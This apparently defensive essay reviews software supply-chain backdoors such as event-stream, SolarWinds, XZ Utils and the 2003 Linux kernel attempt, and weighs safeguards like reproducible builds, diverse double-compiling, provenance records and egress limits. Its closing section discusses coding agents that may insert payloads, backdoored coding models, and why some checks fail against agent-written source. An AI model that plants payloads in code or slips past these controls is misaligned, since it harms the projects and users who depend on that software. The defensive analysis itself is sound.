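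Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that failed logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who is not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ Utils. By then, most distributions that had adopted the backdoored release had done so in pre-release versions.

### Clues that people explained away

In all three of the longer cases, someone had noticed a symptom much earlier. A developer reported the event-stream warning 22 days before anyone suspected an attack. SolarWinds investigated suspicious activity with one customer and two security companies but did not find the cause, and a second customer's report in November 2020 did not lead to the cause either. Red Hat's Linux distributions started showing memory errors 24 days before Freund's discovery, and Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix and then a revised backdoor.

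Most odd warnings have innocent causes, and investigating every one would take a lot of work. But maintainers could reasonably insist on a real explanation, from someone other than the code's author, when a warning involves logins, encryption or network access.

All four payloads were at least partly outside the source code that reviewers normally read, so better review of ordinary changes would have helped little. But four famous cases are too few to show that this is typical.

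Reading the code still helped once people knew where to look. When McVoy posted the two suspicious lines from the Linux copy, one developer called them odd within ten minutes, and another recognised their purpose within half an hour. McVoy had missed the one-character trick. The programmers on the mailing list were experienced, but it helped enormously that someone had already narrowed the search from the whole kernel to two lines.

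None of the four cases involved encoded data or an instruction to an AI system. Encoded data may produce no noticeable symptoms.

### How long malicious packages stay available

Package registries provide many more cases, and they often remove malicious releases quickly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used maintainers' stolen accounts or publishing tokens to publish 41 malicious releases in total. Users who waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided 36 of them, which implies that the registries removed those 36 within about a day.

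PyPI (2025) reports that its staff handled 66% of the year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times are measured from when someone reports a package, not from when the attacker uploads it. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, and was downloaded 37,100 times. If PyPI removed that package within four hours of the first report, the removal would still count as a quick response.

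Deleting a package from PyPI doesn't delete it from mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other organisations maintain. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors and 219 new ones on PyPI. Of the malicious packages it examined, 94.4% attacked during installation. A scanner can look for that behaviour as soon as someone uploads the package, whereas a latent backdoor may do nothing for months.

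Accidental flaws last much longer than most known malware. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) estimates a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm package and the publication of its vulnerability. A payload disguised as such a flaw could plausibly survive for years too, even if the registry removes obvious malware within hours.

### The payloads nobody has found

Known cases can't show how many payloads remain undiscovered. Suppose attackers planted 100 backdoors ten years ago. Ten caused errors that led to their discovery within two months, and the other 90 are still hidden. The public record would contain ten short-lived backdoors, just as it would if the attackers had planted only those ten.

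Known durations are also too short on average because they exclude payloads that haven't been found yet. A list compiled in 2026 can't include a payload planted in 2025 that takes four years to find. Some evidence also disappears. The SolarWinds attackers removed their code from the company's build environment in June 2020, six months before FireEye found the backdoor in already installed software.

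Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see. They catch and mark some, catch another group later, and use the overlap to estimate the population. If two independent searches of the same code found *a* and *b* payloads, with *c* found by both, the estimated total would be

*ab* / *c*.

If two searches each found 20 payloads, with ten in common, the estimated total would be 40. But two searches, like two reviewers, tend to find the same easy payloads, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A payload that no current method can find would not affect the estimate.

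### Safeguards that don't depend on recognising the payload

Nobody can count what review misses, so it makes sense to have safeguards that still work after a miss. Normalisation can erase encoded data that nobody has found. The table shows what several other safeguards can do. Two-person approval only partly protects against a miss, because it still relies on somebody's judgement.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves |
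|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Any kind of payload added between the source code and the release | Any kind already in the source |
| Diverse double-compiling | A backdoor hidden in a compiled compiler | Backdoors in source code, instructions to AI systems and encoded data |
| Provenance records | Any kind in a release that did not come from the project's usual process | Any kind that went through that process |
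| Two-person approval | Any kind that the second person recognises or refuses | Any kind that the second person accepts |
| Isolation and least privilege | Harm from a backdoor or instruction that needs extra access; theft of secrets the agent cannot reach | A backdoor that needs only the program's normal access; encoded data that the agent could already read |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | A backdoor or instruction that needs an outside server | A backdoor that does not; encoded data that leaves with the code |

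### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a program really came from its published source code. It works like this:

1. The project publishes the source code and lists the exact compiler and other tools it used.
2. Its developers remove anything that makes one build differ from another, such as the time of day or the name of a folder.
3. They build the program and publish it with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
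4. Outsiders build the same source with the same tools on their own machines.
5. They compare the hashes. If these differ, someone has to find out why.

A matching hash means that an attacker would have had to compromise the outsiders' machines or the shared tools as well as the project's build server. It doesn't show that the source code is safe. A mismatch may come from a harmless variation that developers overlooked rather than from an attack.

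A second build on a clean machine would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, since it would have produced a different program. Orion's source code is not public, though, so only SolarWinds or a partner with access could have compared the two. A rebuild could also have helped with event-stream. According to Arvanitis and colleagues, the malicious code was in the npm version but not the GitHub one, so a rebuild from GitHub would not have matched the npm package.

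XZ Utils is a harder case because anyone who built it from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, with matching hashes. Building from the public repository would have left out the file that activated the rest of the backdoor, and Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on the day of Freund's discovery. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra file, but archives often contain files that are missing from the repository for legitimate reasons. Jia Tan even used reproducibility as cover, presenting revised backdoor files as easier to reproduce.

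In the Linux case the attacker changed source code, so a reproducible build would have included the change. The main drawback of reproducible builds is having to find and remove all the harmless variation between builds, which can take a lot of work in an old project. Several Linux distributions now rebuild their packages and publish the results, so their users benefit without doing the work themselves.

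### A backdoor in no source file

Reproducible builds rely on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, challenged this assumption in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with an earlier one.

Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could notice this, so the compiler also detects when it is compiling its own source and adds both behaviours to the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, then restores the clean source. The infected compiler then turns clean source into another infected compiler, and the backdoor no longer appears in any source file. If every outsider who rebuilds the program uses that compiler,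 their builds match and all contain the backdoor.

Wheeler answered this argument in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The idea is to check a suspect compiler with the help of a second, unrelated one. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and *T* the second compiler, and write *A*(*s*) for the program that *A* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the test has three steps:

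1. Compile *s* with *T* to get *B* = *T*(*s*).
2. Compile *s* with *B* to get *C* = *B*(*s*).
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B* will differ from *A* because *T* translates code differently. But *B* and a clean *A* both implement *s*, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with a clean *A* reproduces *A*, and compiling *s* with *B* produces *C*, so *A* and *C* should be identical. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor and *T* does not, *C* will be clean and will not match *A*.

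The test requires that *T* compile *s* correctly and contain no backdoor that affects the test, though *T* need not be trustworthy in other respects. *s* must be the source of *A*, and compilation must be reproducible. The machines and the comparison tool must not be compromised. Even a perfect match shows only that *A* corresponds to *s*, which could still contain underhanded code.

Diverse double-compiling would not have exposed any of the four attacks. The SolarWinds attackers, who came closest to Thompson's idea, fed a malicious source file to an uncompromised compiler. The test also needs a second compiler that can compile the first one's source code, and developing one for a complex language is expensive. The test makes the most sense for a few compilers that a huge amount of other software depends on.

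### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and automated process produced a release. On npm and PyPI, the process signs the record with a short-lived certificate tied to its own identity, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. An attacker who uploads a release with a maintainer's stolen password may not be able to produce the usual record.

The reference missing in the 2003 Linux case was a simple, unsigned version of this idea. That attack is the only one of the four in which a routine check of the code's origin revealed the payload. Theodore Ts'o, another Linux developer, argued afterwards that every change should carry a digital signature that anyone could check.

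Provenance would have helped less in the other three cases. SolarWinds' own build server produced the backdoored program, so the server could have issued a genuine provenance record for it. The XZ Utils and event-stream attackers had legitimate publishing rights. Requiring releases to come from a public, automated process would have made it harder for them to add something unseen, but a maintainer can often change that process.

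Santos-Grueiro found that 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages had provenance on at least one release. On crates.io, the Rust registry, 13% of sampled packages had a comparable record, but without the signed statement. The samples covered packages that publish regularly, so the shares among all packages are probably lower.

Someone also has to check the records of a release's origin. Since November 2025, pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, has offered an optional rule that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had enabled it. The rule blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. Most of these were false alarms caused by maintainers publishing fixes for older versions by hand. One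 security fix caused 14 of the 16 blocks among the popular packages, and 994 repositories had made an exception for it.

Only 17.5% of the compromised npm packages had enough earlier evidence for the rule to flag anything. In the reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of them. The benefit is modest, and the rule can also block a security update.

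Waiting a day before installing new releases did better. pnpm has done this by default since version 11, though it still allows a newer release when no older one fits. The wait works only if somebody else finds the payload first, and a day would have made no difference in the event-stream, SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents one account from merging or publishing a change alone, but its value depends on what the second person sees. In the event-stream case, a second maintainer would have approved a new dependency before its malicious version came out. They would have seen the malicious code only if approval had also covered every update to that dependency.

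A rule requiring a second approval for each XZ Utils release would have brought in the original maintainer, who might have noticed the extra file. But he had said he had little capacity for the project, and he may have missed a deliberate typo in another of Jia Tan's changes. An attacker with several fake identities could also eventually supply both approvals. Source code approval would not have affected the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers bypassed it during the build. In the Linux case, an official approval process already existed, and the attacker's attempt to avoid it helped expose the change.

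The main drawback is the time it takes the second person. Projects already skip this step when they are busy, as Bodkin and colleagues found for accounts that merge hundreds of pull requests a quarter. A newer way of publishing on npm requires approval with a second login factor. This makes a stolen token less useful, but it doesn't require a second person to approve the release.

### Isolation and outgoing traffic

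Isolation means running a program where it cannot reach other programs, files or machines. Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. Both are meant to limit the harm a payload can do if it runs.

Arvanitis and colleagues think isolating the individual package would probably have stopped the event-stream attack. The package was supposed to transform data and had no reason to touch the file system. Isolating the whole wallet app might not have helped, since the app needed access to the keys the attacker wanted. They also argue that static analysis would probably have missed the encrypted code, and that running the program in a test environment would probably not have activated it.

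A more unusual proposed defence is to rebuild a package from its behaviour. A tool feeds the package many inputs, works out what it computes and writes a replacement that does the same. Hidden side effects do not carry over, because they never affected the results. This would probably have removed the payload from event-stream, but it seems practical only for packages with a simple, well-defined job.

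Removing unnecessary connections between programs can help too. The XZ Utils backdoor reached the login service because some Linux distributions had added a component that loaded XZ's code. As part of a general clean-up in February 2024, a developer proposed that the component stop loading that code. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that this change would apparently have defeated the attack. Isolation within one machine would have done little against the 2003 kernel backdoor, because the kernel enforces that isolation.

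Limits on outgoing traffic would have made the biggest difference in the SolarWinds attack, which potentially exposed nearly 18,000 organisations. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware. It had seen the attackers get no further at victims whose firewalls blocked the connection attempts. SolarWinds' chief executive said that servers running Orion, the compromised software, had no need to contact unknown machines on the internet.

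CISA supported the general advice to allow only necessary traffic but called it impractical to impose specific settings on every agency. Some agencies need more connections than others, and somebody has to maintain the list of exceptions. Still, restricting traffic looked better than monitoring it in this case, because CISA knew of no technology for spotting unusual network behaviour, in government or private use, that would have detected or prevented the attack.

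Allowing the Copay app to contact only approved addresses might also have kept the stolen keys from reaching the attacker's server. This limit would not have stopped the XZ Utils attacker, who would have connected from outside, or the Linux backdoor, which needed no network connection.

### Code written by agents

Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling check whether a finished program matches its source code, and they work the same way whoever wrote that code. A coding agent normally writes source code, so a payload it adds is already there before the build begins. The finished program would match its source, and these methods would not expose the payload.

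Provenance records need more adaptation. They identify the repository and the automated process but not whether a person or a model wrote a particular line. A project could also sign a record of the model, its instructions and its session, so that anyone who found a payload could more easily trace the agent's other changes. But outsiders could not verify that record by repeating the session, because a model often writes different code when given the same instructions.

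Like Thompson's compiler, a coding model with a backdoor turns clean input into a program with a backdoor. Wheeler's test does not work on such a model. Two models without backdoors can write completely different programs for the same request, so a mismatch would not be evidence of sabotage. Defenders do have one advantage over Thompson's victims, because the model outputs source code that people and tools can inspect.

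Isolation, least privilege and traffic limits have been easier to adapt, and Microsoft's advice on agents already includes all three. An alert about outgoing traffic led AISI to the July 2026 incident. There appears to be no published figure for how many companies restrict their agents this way or how many payloads the restrictions stop. Merged code leaves the agent's sandbox, so a company has to limit the finished program separately.
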